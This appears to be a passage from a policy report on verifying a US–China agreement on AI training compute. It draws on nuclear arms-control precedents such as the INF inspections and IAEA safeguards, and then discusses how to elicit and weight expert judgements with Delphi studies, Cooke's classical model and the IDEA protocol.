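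Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. One dispute concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The technique was physically possible, but the practical danger depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard evasion would be and the consequences for a state caught trying it. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine which standard of verification to adopt.

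The sensors that negotiators lacked in 1963 now exist, but the inspections they argued about still have no legal force. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system, a planned network of 300 sensor stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty would also allow inspections at the site of a suspected test if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and eight had not done so when Baker wrote.

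An AI agreement would need similar numbers. In the earlier example of a precise feasibility claim, the requirement was an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared training run before it finished. Engineers can estimate whether power sensors would meet that requirement, but only the two governments can decide whether it is high enough.

### Inspectors at the missile bases

A government that refuses inspections may accept them later. The Soviet Union rejected them in the first round of strategic arms talks, which ended in 1972, because it feared espionage. The resulting agreements formally authorised verification only by satellites and other national technical means. Fifteen years later, the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let American inspectors into Soviet missile facilities.

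Most of the inspections were technically simple. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other made a limited number of visits to those sites each year to count and measure the missiles. The hosts escorted the inspectors and examined their equipment for signs of espionage, while the inspectors could test the equipment against calibration standards to check that the hosts had not sabotaged it. Under the INF Treaty and START I, a 1991 treaty that limited long-range weapons, the two countries also set up permanent monitoring around three missile assembly plants. Thirty monitors lived near each plant and watched its perimeter without going inside. They checked any outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary.

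Counting alone was not always enough to verify compliance. The treaty banned the SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, a longer-range missile. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes their first stages as identical. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons outside the launch canister with radiation detectors. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they produced different neutron patterns. Inspectors could therefore identify the missile without opening the canister and exposing the warhead's design.

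Analysts often contrast past arms control with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts can independently validate the physical measurements used in arms control, but argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Help Net Security adds that a model's code and weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not outwardly show whether it would escalate a conflict. These are good reasons to doubt that a Verifier could check how a military model will behave. They matter much less for a rule about the size of training runs, since chips and electricity are physical, like missiles, and Help Net Security proposes computing power as a starting point.

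For the running case, the harder problem is finding a measurement as reliable as the neutron count. The neutron count worked because it depended directly on the warheads, which the Soviet operator could not easily change for the inspector's visit. A data centre's power draw depends on the work the operator chooses to run, so a state willing to accept some extra cost might be able to disguise it. The INF inspections are therefore a precedent for bringing instruments to a sensitive site, but not for relying on a reading that the Prover can adjust.

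Past arms control treaties provide limited evidence about how well inspections work. Across the INF Treaty, START I and its successor New START, Baker found only one case in which a state alleged a secret and serious violation. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American verification was adequate and gives most of the credit to national technical means. The INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the case is weak evidence of how well they worked. Governments can also agree to an intrusive mechanism and learn little from it, as reportedly happened with permanent monitoring at the plants, which New START's negotiators dropped because it was expensive and not very useful.

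### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept verification by the IAEA. Under the standard arrangement, a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check these accounts, usually every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, aiming to notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. They also seal containers, install cameras and verify the layout of buildings. Baker found no known attempt by any state to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards.

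Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the declared facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting, and came close to producing a weapon. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements without the IAEA noticing at the time. In the IAEA's terms, inspectors mostly checked that declarations were correct and had little power to check that they were complete.

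The system's designers had never meant it to find secret facilities, so the instruments had not failed. Baker collects several explanations for this gap. Negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They may have thought that a self-contained fuel cycle was too difficult for most states, that far-reaching access was politically impossible, or that the available search methods were too poor. Baker notes that experts usually offer little evidence for these explanations, but the explanations have close parallels in AI. An agreement that covered only declared data centres, on the assumption that nobody could build a large one in secret, would repeat the mistake.

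After 1991 the IAEA first used powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and requiring states to provide designs of new facilities earlier. It then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a template for supplementary agreements published in 1997. States that adopt the protocol must also report activities such as manufacturing centrifuges and nuclear research that doesn't involve nuclear material. Inspectors may visit such places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take samples anywhere in the country. They can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for uranium particles that the state has not explained.

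The new powers spread more slowly than the old ones because each state had to agree to and ratify them. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear states have done so, but many have not. Baker infers that an AI regime should start with flexible authority so that it can improve without a new treaty. Negotiators might resist this flexibility because their governments would not know what they were agreeing to.

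Even with the protocol, the IAEA seems to depend on tips from intelligence agencies to learn where to look, and Baker considers those tips irreplaceable. The IAEA has no systematic way to find a secret plant, and an intelligence agency that knows about one may lack the IAEA's credibility with other governments. Similarly, satellite images and a right of inspection would each be much less useful alone for finding hidden data centres, so rating either by itself would understate its value to the regime.

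Sampling is a less encouraging precedent. The IAEA found uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran tried and failed to explain them. A state that moved its AI chips out of a hidden data centre would leave behind cables, cooling equipment and a large electrical connection, all of which have innocent uses, so inspectors would probably have to arrive while the chips were still there.

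### Access that reassures and access that exposes

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have offered a general explanation for why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the access that provides it can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from a distance and must enter facilities where permitted and forbidden activities take place side by side.

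A simplified version treats access as a single quantity. Let a_need be the least access that would satisfy the Verifier and a_max the most that the Prover would tolerate. The two can agree only if

a_need ≤ a_max.

In 1963 the stated positions were seven and three, so they did not overlap. The neutron detector reduced a_need by letting inspectors learn what they needed without seeing inside the canister. New START's inspectors used an even simpler method. The host opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

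Technologies differ in how easily they allow this. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or weapons inside a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification regime, although political disputes also contributed to this. Daley places AI computing between these cases. A large cluster of chips is bulky and uses a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

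Daley then argues that AI makes the trade-off unstable, and that a technically better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach. The reference case is almost identical to the running one. Software that finds an undeclared run in a stream of monitoring data can also find other things there. Chip certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The Prover must also consider what a rival could infer from the stored data years later with better software. It therefore shares less, which leaves the Verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and so increases the original fear of espionage.

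In the simplified version, better analysis lowers both a_need and a_max, and the outcome depends on which falls faster. Daley does not measure either. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that the cycle is inevitable, since the superpowers accepted more intrusive inspections over time, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. The IAEA also reported in 1998 that it had found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. But the IAEA is an international body, and a bilateral agreement might send the data straight to the rival. Nuclear inspectors also lacked software that could combine their records with satellite images, hiring data and scientific publications. Daley's mechanism seems plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

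Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the Prover should be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and disclosed. The soft covers did this for warheads. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited AI verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could achieve filterability against a state. Even if it could, national intelligence agencies could still draw inferences from other sources.

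A change that raises a mechanism's detection score can lower its confidentiality score. For example, replacing one power sensor per rack with one per chip would help the Verifier find undeclared work, but would also give it a more detailed record of everything else the data centre does. An analyst who raised the detection score without reconsidering the confidentiality score would count the change as an improvement with no drawback.

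### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker is more hopeful, but only conditionally. Baker's 2023 paper considers agreements on very large training runs that states would verify through functions built into chips. Baker lists the pressures that shaped nuclear negotiations, such as protecting commercial secrets and satisfying individual American senators, and judges that the main obstacles for AI would be fears about secrecy and security, direct costs, and a lack of legal and cultural precedent.

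Baker looked for nuclear counterparts to the obstacles facing AI verification. States might hesitate to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Companies might not want inspectors near their chips, but states have allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs. By rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost less than, or about as much as, the nuclear safeguards states have accepted, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. On precedent, the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors.

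Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable, secure ways to check chips without exposing private information, and on governments setting up an initial system that they can easily strengthen. Developing the checks is most of the technical problem, and three years later Ansari still judged that on-chip metering required research and development. Baker therefore shows that if the engineering succeeds, the political obstacles have precedents, but this does not favour one technical approach over another.

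The cost comparison also leaves out hardware, because an inspection budget does not pay for new chips. Replacing four million H100s might cost $120 billion, a one-time expense 800 times the IAEA's annual spending on verification. Baker accepted that further research and a narrow rule would have to bring manufacturing and computing costs down. Baker also thought states would probably tolerate less expense for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

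### Precedents for Washington and Beijing

The missile treaties bound Washington and Moscow, so they are weaker evidence about Beijing. Some researchers look instead at cases where rivals worked together on technical problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety.

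These are good precedents for joint testing, which requires less from governments than a treaty does. But the 1988 experiment took place months after the INF Treaty was signed, when relations were improving quickly. That improvement may explain both the treaty and the experiment. If so, a similar experiment between the United States and China would be as much a sign of better relations as a way to produce them.

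In November 2026 Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, used past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries. They discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, and how the two sides could develop verification technology that both trust. They do not treat the precedents as settling which mechanisms to use, and they think finding mutually acceptable ones will take further research and testing that involves public authorities and industry.

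The recent diplomatic record is less encouraging. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past efforts at AI dialogue turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. This evidence matters because it is more recent than the Cold War successes and concerns the two governments that would have to sign.

### How much the cases can support

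Baker reports that the strongest widely used system in each of the three nuclear categories has had no known major failure. But each has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Catching three violations out of three is consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a true detection rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Detecting all six of North Korea's tests raises that lower bound to about 61%, but North Korea announced its tests rather than trying to hide them. Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested, because no state is known to have tried to build a secret fuel-cycle facility while under one. That may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because the states willing to accept it are those least inclined to cheat.

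Undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Baker thinks there have probably been few, since states often want others to know about their weapons and new leaders sometimes reveal old programmes. However, Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs.

The choice of cases creates another bias. A study of concluded treaties will find many governments that accepted inspections, because refusing them often meant there was no treaty. The American think tank CNAS (2022) gives a more mixed picture by comparing the successful ban on blinding lasers with failed attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Baker's advice to begin with a weak system and improve it has the same problem. All the strongest nuclear systems began that way, but so did the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections and still has none. An analyst would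 have to count the weak regimes that stayed weak to know whether starting with a weak system helps.

Computation also differs from nuclear material in important ways. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and although critics think the figure should be several times smaller, the physical requirement is fixed. Developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would match today's 10²⁶ after three years and fall well below the threshold for declaration. An essay from NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply the counting and capping of arms control to AI, which it describes as a general-purpose capability and the object of an industrial competition. Dual use alone does not rule out verification, since the IAEA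 monitors material that civilian industry uses, but NIPP's point about competition is harder to answer. Daley, too, regards the analogy as "methodological, not strategic", since a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning an AI race may have no reason to want restraint.

These limits matter less for some conclusions than for others. One case is enough to refute the claim that no major power would ever let a rival's inspectors into its missile bases. It takes much more evidence to show that China would admit American inspectors to its data centres, because that depends on the relationship, the secrets at stake and what China gets in return. Past treaties also cannot show that a new device will detect cheating.

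| AI mechanism | Closest precedent | What governments accepted | What the precedent leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Visits to missile bases under the INF Treaty and START I | A rival's inspectors, under escort, at military sites | Whether inspectors can tell what the chips are computing |
| Power sensors and network taps | IAEA cameras and automatic radiation detectors | Foreign equipment left running in sensitive plants | Whether the readings expose a run that the operator tries to disguise |
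| Searches for hidden data centres | The Additional Protocol | Sampling at almost any location | Whether anyone would know where to look |
| Interviews with staff | IAEA interviews under the Additional Protocol | Questions to people in nuclear programmes | Whether enough people would know about a highly automated project |
| Certificates signed by chips | Missile flight-test data under START I | A ban on hiding most of the data that missiles broadcast in tests | Whether the Prover could forge the certificates |

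The precedent for chip certificates is the weakest. Under START I, each side broadcast data from its missile tests and could encrypt or physically conceal the data only 11 times a year. The testing country's engineers needed accurate data, so falsifying the broadcast would have been awkward, and the other side could also track the flight by radar. A Prover has no comparable need for an accurate certificate, and it can spend years trying to extract the key from a chip in its own building.

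## Expert interviews, surveys and structured elicitation

Analysts who compare verification mechanisms question experts as well as reading papers. People who attack chips for a living, for example, are best placed to judge whether a state could extract a key from one, and they have not published everything they know. Experts can supply such unpublished facts, find errors in an analysis, or estimate something nobody yet knows, such as how long engineers will need to build a secure network tap.

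Finding flaws in a design and estimating how long it will take to develop call for different methods. One engineer can show that a design is broken, even if many colleagues missed the flaw. But nobody can check an estimate of development time in advance, so until that time has passed, its credibility depends on how the analyst chose the experts, worded the question and combined the answers.

### RAND's eighteen interviews

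Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 people for their RAND report, seeking expertise in computer security, hardware, machine learning and AI policy. They drew on their professional networks, approached authors whose papers they had read, and followed up recommendations from the first interviewees. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers worked from a list of questions but dropped or added some depending on what each person knew.

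The interviewers could show interviewees draft figures from the report. They asked experts with broad knowledge whether the four subgoals were a valid way to divide up verification, whether any promising mechanism was missing, and whether the researchers had misjudged what any mechanism could do. They asked specialists narrower questions. One was how precisely physical measurements could show a chip's utilization, which affects how much undeclared work a power sensor would miss. Another was how far operators could automate data centre maintenance, which affects how many potential whistleblowers a secret site would have.

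Some interviewees supplied information that would be hard to find in print. A state that wanted to defeat a secure chip or a network tap would probably need hardware security researchers, so Baker and colleagues considered whether a Verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report a violation. One academic told them that maybe a handful of American groups do very good offensive research on hardware, and that these groups know each other. The same academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. These rough guesses from two people are enough to show that the idea is worth pursuing, but they are less useful for the running case, in which the United States would need to know about researchers in China.

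The interviews could not produce a group ranking. The closest question on the list was how promising each category of mechanism seemed overall, but the interviewers had no common scale for the answers and did not plan to ask everyone the same questions. An interviewee who had just studied a draft figure might also have adopted its categories. An expert who raises no objection to the entry on satellites, for example, may agree with it or may know nothing about satellites. Baker and colleagues used the interviews to validate their findings, and for that purpose a few well-chosen critics can be more useful than a large sample.

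### Two Delphi studies

A Delphi study collects comparable answers from a group of experts. The organisers send the experts a questionnaire, show them a summary of the anonymous answers and the reasons for them, and let them revise their answers in another round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone eminent. Sharing reasons also helps the experts notice when they disagree only because they read a definition differently.

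*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts estimated the probability and severity of 24 risks. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies took no additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

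That interval shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. The average could still be far from the truth, since all 272 experts could be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

The figures also depend on wording. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. These thresholds equate one death with $100,000, so an expert who thought mainly about money could reach the catastrophic level much sooner than one who thought about lives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The scale did not fit the item on the welfare of AI systems. Several experts said their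 ratings for it reflected their uncertainty about the question, and the researchers left it out of their main chart.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that aims to map disagreements instead of resolving them. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists to answer questions about the future of AI governance in Europe. Twenty-two replied in the first round and 19 in the second. Twelve of them took part in both rounds, so the panel had 29 members.

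The experts rated the probability and the desirability of eight statements separately. One statement was that the EU would create new ways for citizens to participate in AI governance, such as citizen panels. The experts tended to see greater citizen participation as desirable but less probable. A study of verification mechanisms would also need to ask about feasibility and desirability separately, because an expert who thinks inspections are essential may otherwise rate them as more workable than they are.

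Unlike in the usual procedure, Ojanen and colleagues reported only general findings from the first round and let new people join the second. This suited their aim of collecting many views, but the study cannot show whether experts would have changed their minds after seeing each other's reasons. The sample was also so small that one person's answer could change the level of consensus reported. The researchers called consensus high when more than 80% of respondents chose the same end of the scale. With 22 respondents, that takes 18 people. If one of them had answered differently, the share would have been 77% and the consensus would have been labeled medium.

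One survey dropped ranking questions after the first round because respondents found some of them difficult and considered many options equal. Experts asked to rank twenty verification mechanisms would probably have the same trouble, especially since the mechanisms serve different subgoals.

### The closest panels to a ranking of mechanisms

Neither Delphi study ranks verification mechanisms, and no published panel appears to have done so. The closest is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which covered 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. Fifty-three experts gave each area they knew a score from 1 to 5 for importance and another for tractability. An area's "promise" score is the product of its two averages.

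On average, about five people assessed each area. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with an average importance rating of 5.00 from three people and an average tractability rating of 4.25 from four. If one of the three importance ratings had been 4 instead of 5, the area's score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and its rank to third. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

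The experts rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to make enough progress with $10 million over two years. These included supply-chain integrity and confidential computing (which relies on trusted execution environments), both of which on-chip verification mechanisms need.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of making AI more secure. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing a model's weights ranked eighth. A hub for security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so a funder's list would depend heavily on the criterion used. The experts judged confidential computing and the tamper-proof module as protection against thieves, rather than against an owner who wants to deceive a Verifier.

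A proper expert panel on verification would be hard to fill. About a tenth of the people invited by Ojanen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues took part. IFP counts roughly 50 people working on technical AI verification, so inviting all of them would produce about five responses at a similar rate. Organisers would have to recruit from neighbouring fields such as hardware security and nuclear safeguards, and probably pay participants for their time.

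### Three answers about one device

Suppose an analyst finds three experts and asks how long it will be until a network tap is ready. They answer 2, 4 and 10 years. The mean is 5.3 years and the median is 4. If the analyst has reason to trust the first expert most and gives the three answers weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4 years.

A negotiator who needs the tap within four and a half years would reject it based on the mean estimate but accept it based on the weighted one. Reversing the weights would give 7.4 years, so an analyst can change the answer substantially by choosing which experts to weight more heavily.

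The mean can't be calculated if an expert answers "never", but the median of 2, 4 and "never" is still 4. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners when AI would go from matching human intelligence to far surpassing it. The median forecast was 2038, but twenty respondents said it would never happen. An analyst who leaves out the "never" answers before taking a median will get a date that is too early.

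Before averaging the three experts' answers, the analyst should find out why they disagree. The first may have been thinking of a prototype in a friendly laboratory, and the third of devices installed in hundreds of buildings that can withstand attacks by the Chinese state. In that case they have answered different questions, and the average would not be a valid estimate for either device.

### Writing a question with one meaning

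Even good experts may decline to answer vague questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked a group made up mostly of cybersecurity specialists how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. The question did not describe the implementation, and 48% reasonably chose "it depends entirely on implementation".

"How feasible are network taps?" has the same fault. For the running case, a better question would be:

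> What is the probability that, by 1 January 2030, engineers will have built a network tap that gives the United States at least an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations in a declared Chinese data centre before the run finishes? The tap must raise no more than one false alarm a year for every hundred compliant data centres. Assume that the operator and the Chinese government are hiding the run together, with a hundred specialists, a year to prepare, and unsupervised access to the chips but not to the tap. Assume also that the US and Chinese governments have agreed to install the tap and will spend $100 million a year on developing it from January 2027.

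The question specifies the deadline, the standard of success and the adversary. Experts are also told to assume that the two governments have agreed, so that doubts about whether China would agree do not lower their technical estimates. The analyst can ask about China's consent separately. The analyst can also change one clause at a time to see how much it affects the answers. If the estimates rise from 30% to 90% when the adversary is changed from a state to a single dishonest company, the experts think most of the difficulty lies in resisting a state.

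O'Brien and colleagues took a similar approach. They asked whether about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" in an area. The question sets a budget and a deadline but doesn't define "significant". They point out that this wording puts slow and expensive research at a disadvantage. A funder with a much larger budget and more time, such as a billion dollars over ten years, would need to ask the question again with those figures.

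Precise questions are long, and experts may misread them or give up, so it helps to test the questions first. O'Brien and colleagues tested their survey on a small group and then changed the scales and descriptions. Ojanen and colleagues tried out their questions at a round table in Brussels.

### Weights from questions with known answers

If the experts all understand a question but still disagree about it, the analyst has to decide how much to trust each of them. Reputation may reflect publications more than judgement. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from around 1990, tests the experts instead. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers, and a fairly demanding one.

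The analyst first writes seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives about ten as the usual number and requires them to come from the experts' field. For each question, the experts usually give three figures: a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. They answer the questions of interest in the same form.

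The analyst then counts where the true values fell. Here are invented results for two experts who answered ten seed questions:

| Position of the true value | Expected from a well-calibrated expert | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the low figure and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the median and the high figure | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high figure | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

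Half of the true values fell outside the ranges that Expert B was 90% sure of. The calibration score turns this into a probability. If N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true values in each row and pᵢ the expected share, the score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. It is approximately the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Expert A scores 0.68 and Expert B scores 0.014.

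Calibration alone would reward someone who gave uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added a score for informativeness. The analyst sets a scale slightly wider than all the answers to a question and works out the share rᵢ of the scale that lies in each of the expert's four intervals. The score for one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

which is higher when the expert concentrates the probability in a small part of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20 years, suppose Expert A gives 2, 6 and 15 years and Expert B gives 2, 4 and 8. Expert A scores 0.25, and Expert B, whose range is narrower, scores 0.88.

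An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, with I averaged over the seed questions, but it is zero if C falls below a cut-off. If the ranges above are typical of each expert, the product is 0.17 for A and about 0.012 for B. A would then receive 93% of the weight, because B's precision does not make up for being wrong so often. With a cut-off of 0.05, A would receive all of the weight.

The last step is to combine the experts' probability distributions rather than their best guesses. Suppose the three experts on network taps answer the long question above by giving probabilities of 80%, 30% and 5% that the device will exist by 2030. The combined probability is 57.5% with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 38% with equal weights. Either figure is more useful to a negotiator with a deadline than an average best guess of 3.4 or 5.3 years.

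Good seed questions about AI verification would be hard to find. An analyst might ask how accurately an unpublished laboratory test identified training runs from their power draw, or how long researchers took to break a particular security chip. But an expert who answers questions about power draw well may be poor at predicting engineering schedules. To elicit readiness dates, the analyst would therefore need seed questions about past development times, with enough details removed that the experts could not recognize the case and recall the answer.

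### Whether the weights improve the answer

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. This is a strong reason to check experts' calibration before relying on their ranges, however the experts are weighted.

Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. This in-sample result is weaker evidence for the weights than it looks, because the analysts tested them on the same seed questions they had used to set them. An expert who got several answers right by luck would gain weight and then appear to justify it.

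Colson and Cooke say that researchers can rarely test the weights on the questions of real interest. Organisations tend to consult experts about things that nobody can measure soon. Cooke (2013) recounts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that, since the release of a database of past studies in 2008, researchers have therefore split the seed questions, using one set to calculate the weights and the other to test them.

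Splitting ten questions leaves little data for either task. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. This expert has a 1% chance of looking well calibrated on ten questions, by capturing at least nine true values, but a 19% chance on five questions, by capturing at least four. Weights based on half the questions are therefore worse than those a real study would use, which makes the model look less effective than it is.

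*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) kept more of the data by leaving out one seed question at a time. It found that both Cooke's weights and equal weights did significantly better than the single best expert. But leaving out one question introduces a bias against performance weights. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's weight goes up, and the analyst then tests that higher weight on the same question.

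Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' judgments into a single prediction. They report that combining whole distributions with performance weights and taking the median gave a 58% improvement over a simple average of the experts' medians. Using equal weights instead gave a 29% improvement, so asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions achieved half of the gain without performance weights.

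For AI verification, this suggests collecting full ranges from every expert, using seed questions where good ones exist, and reporting results under both equal and performance weights. If the two results are about the same, the choice of weights does not matter. If they differ, readers should be told that the conclusion depends on how a few experts scored on perhaps ten seed questions.

### The IDEA protocol

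Cooke's model gives little guidance on whether experts should talk to each other. According to Burgman and Wintle, researchers generally agree that structured questioning of groups can reduce bias, but still disagree about performance weights and how to handle interaction between experts. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts discuss the question but give their final estimates individually.

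Each expert first investigates the question alone and answers in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a percentage for how likely the range is to contain the truth. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from choosing a number and then adding a small margin. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss their reasons, share evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. Each expert makes a second estimate in private. The analyst combines these second estimates, usually with equal weights, but can use Cooke's weights if the study includes seed questions.

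In the network tap example, the expert who said 10 years might describe an attack during the discussion that the others had not considered. The group could then move towards 10 years, even though a median or a performance weight would have discounted that answer. The protocol would let an expert who found the attack unconvincing keep their original estimate.

### Who is on the panel

Overconfidence is the easiest bias to treat, because seed questions expose it. An analyst without time for a full calibration study can give the experts some practice questions and show them how often their ranges missed the correct answer. Recording the date and repeating the exercise also helps, because predictions can change within months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, many respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had revised their predictions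 within the previous few months, and they answered before news of the summer's major AI security incidents could affect their views.

Shared professional networks are harder to correct for. Asking interviewees to recommend others, as Baker and colleagues did, is a good way to find specialists but tends to lead to people who think alike. Panels also overlap, since Tkeshelashvili is also a co-author of the risk Delphi by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that study's co-authors served as its experts. The formula for overlapping literature reviews applies here too. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, 18 experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more experts would never raise that figure above 2. If recruiting from different fields, countries and institutions reduced the correlation to 0.2, the same 18 would be equivalent to about 4.1. Organisers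 should therefore look for different kinds of experts before they look for more of them.

Experts may also be rating their own proposals. O'Brien and colleagues recruited respondents largely by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. All but one of the 53 respondents identified at least one area as both important and tractable. The researchers interpret this as broad optimism, but the same result would be expected if respondents were judging their own line of work.

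Gekker and colleagues faced a commercial conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing of AI systems, and its researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses these interests at length. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before they began and asked them to look for features of the method that could favour the authors' companies. A panel on verification could also record who invented or sells each mechanism and calculate the ranking with and without those people's ratings. The field is so small, though, that removing every expert with an interest in a mechanism might leave nobody who understands it.

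Some of the most relevant expertise is secret. The RAND team's list of selected technical challenges includes none for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work, partly because the research was unclassified. Readers could easily mistake that gap for a sign that these methods are ready. People with government experience will answer surveys, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues show with 111 respondents, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The organisers promised strict confidentiality and published only combined results and unattributed comments. A government could survey people with security clearances about verification in the same way and publish the distribution of answers without the reasons, but outsiders would then have to take the reasoning on trust.

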